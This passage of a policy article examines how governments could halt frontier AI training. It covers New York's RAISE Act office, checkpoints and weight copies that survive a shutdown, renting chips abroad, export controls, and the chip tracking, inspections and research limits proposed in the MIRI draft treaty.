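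The officials who will handle New York's reports are only starting work. The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the governor thought the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". In November the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit.

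The registration duty would miss a hidden project. The 10-megawatt site in the earlier example would need 294 days to reach 10^26 operations, and a project without customers has no revenue, so it wouldn't have to register however much it trained. But if New York or Washington later decided to halt frontier training, officials could use the register to see which large companies to order to stop and whom to contact.

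### Why a power cut loses the developer little

Cutting all the power stops a training run at once and erases whatever was in the chips' memory. Because the chips depend on one another's results, cutting power to even part of the site will usually interrupt the whole run. But the developer loses little work, since in the earlier example of a 90-day run with 10,000 checkpoints, it saves a copy of the model every 13 minutes. If it also keeps copies somewhere else, it can resume from the latest one on other chips.

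The developer also keeps every model it has finished. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about 1 terabyte. That much data fits on a portable drive, and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in a little over two hours.

Officials could order the company to delete its weights, but they couldn't check that it had. Ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips, in addition to the checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and points out that a developer could extract a secret copy from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

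Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can then run a copy of it. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold 1 terabyte of weights, and the MIRI draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 outside monitored buildings. Closing a large data center still limits how widely anyone can use the model, because 13 chips could do far less work than it can.

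### How soon others catch up

Even if nobody copies the weights, other developers soon build something similar. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by about four months. So a government that closed a site because of a dangerous new capability might have only about four months before anybody could download a model with the same capability, and it could not recall the downloaded copies.

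The four-month lag describes models in general, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. It also comes from a period when nearly everyone was free to train models. If a ban also stopped the developers of open models, they would no longer catch up at that speed. The figure applies best when a government closes one site or company while the others carry on.

The staff also keep their skills. When China's tutoring companies closed, some tutors went on teaching privately. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They add that many people believe a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. A government that wanted to restart a banned project elsewhere might need to recruit only part of that group.

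Researchers can continue some of their work with few chips, for example by testing a new training method on a small model. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week. The draft treaty would leave training runs below that size unmonitored, because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. But a method that works on a small model may also improve a large one.

### Moving the work abroad

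A developer can start again in another country, as many bitcoin miners did after China's ban, but a replacement data center that draws one gigawatt would take a year or more to build. The chips could be moved much sooner, unless the government took custody of them, but they would be of little use until someone had a data center with enough power and cooling.

Renting chips that are already running in another country is quicker than building a new data center, which takes years. A developer can send a checkpoint to a cloud company abroad in hours or days, even though it may be several times larger than the weights alone because it includes other numbers needed to resume training. The main obstacle is finding enough free chips, since probably few cloud companies could offer 100,000 at short notice.

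Export controls are poorly suited to rented chips because they mainly restrict shipments, and a customer who rents a chip never receives it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department promised to limit shipments to Southeast Asia. Those limits could reduce the number of new chips for Chinese companies to rent there, but they wouldn't by themselves end rentals of chips already installed.

American law sometimes treats a transfer as an export even when nothing crosses a border. Under the rule on "deemed exports", Scher and colleagues note, a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign person. A similar rule could cover renting out controlled chips. Cloud companies would then have to find out who their customers really were, and Huawei's use of shell companies to buy from TSMC suggests how difficult that could be. Rented chips are easier for an enforcer in one respect,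 because the cloud company can cut off the customer without moving anything.

A government can also regulate access to its own market. New York's rules apply to any large developer that deploys a frontier model in the state, wherever it has its headquarters, so a company that sells to New Yorkers can't escape them by moving its training abroad. The rules don't apply to a company that gives up those customers, or to a foreign government's secret project.

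### What one country could achieve alone

The United States could stop more training than any other country could, because most AI chips are in American data centers. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only around six months into an American pause. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

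Both figures are rough. Chinese developers might slow down without new American models and papers to learn from, or speed up if American researchers moved to China. Developers who caught up with the current frontier would also still have to get from there to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take.

A national ban would still prevent accidents during training at home. It would also stop the largest runs for as long as foreign developers had fewer chips, and the delay would give the government time to negotiate. But it couldn't prevent harm from a model trained abroad, and the country's citizens could download that model if the developer published the weights.

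### Keeping track of every chip

The MIRI draft treaty would make it much harder to reuse chips after a shutdown. Each country would have to keep a record of the location and, where possible, the serial numbers of the chips in every registered cluster, and update it at least every 90 days. The country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and an international technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't hide a chip by reporting it broken.

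Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-member countries. Customers in those countries could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban these rentals too if necessary.

Under the treaty, private owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, under inspection. If the US government seized the chips instead, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in Colossus 2 alone would cost about $44 billion.

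Inspectors would have to stay after a shutdown, because the owner could otherwise switch the site back on. If a country left the treaty and took back a site like Colossus 2, it could reach the treaty's limit for a training run, 10^24 operations, in about half an hour with the site running at 40% of its top speed. At that speed, the site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in ten days.

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI. They rely on inspections and the threat of a response to deter governments from leaving the agreement. This is a weakness because other governments would have to respond within days if one left.

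### Restricting research and existing models

The treaty would restrict research on better training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. If it banned a type of research outright, members would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

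Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would have less reason to work on weapons elsewhere. Paying 5,000 AI researchers a hypothetical $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about a ninth of the price of the chips in Colossus 2.

The treaty does less about models that are already public. People could keep using them, because Scher and colleagues didn't consider the models of 2025 dangerous enough to require control. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could also reach the treaty's limit on further training, 10^23 operations, in 73 days. If a public model were dangerous without further training, inspectors would have to control inference as well, even on very small clusters. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult, so he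 wants governments to stop anyone from training such models in the first place.

### Cost, intrusion and political will

Under the treaty, a site must switch off its chips if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. Inspectors can't yet reliably tell banned training from permitted work, so many data centers might have to close at first, along with services people already use. Those closures could cost far more than the inspectors' salaries. Some chips could keep serving customers if the connections between groups of chips were slow, but someone would first have to install and check the equipment. Barnett expects restraint to require greater sacrifices as businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI.

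Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They answer that a race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it, which they consider a greater authoritarian danger. They also point to inspections that Americans already accept. Each commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident federal inspectors, and meat producers can't slaughter animals without an inspector present.

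Those examples support putting inspectors in data centers more strongly than they support watching people because of what they know. The closer precedent for watching people is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person produced it. Courts have never settled whether that secrecy rule violates free speech. The government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

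Scott Alexander doubts that a halt could last for many decades. In Astral Codex Ten, he notes that the START nuclear treaties collapsed after a few decades and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. He also thinks that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. Under Plan A, the United States and China would instead let AI advance up to a shared limit and raise that limit together. Companies would have more reason to accept this, but it would be harder to enforce than a halt because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted frontier training from banned training.

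Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions as concern grows. Taiwan would also be a difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
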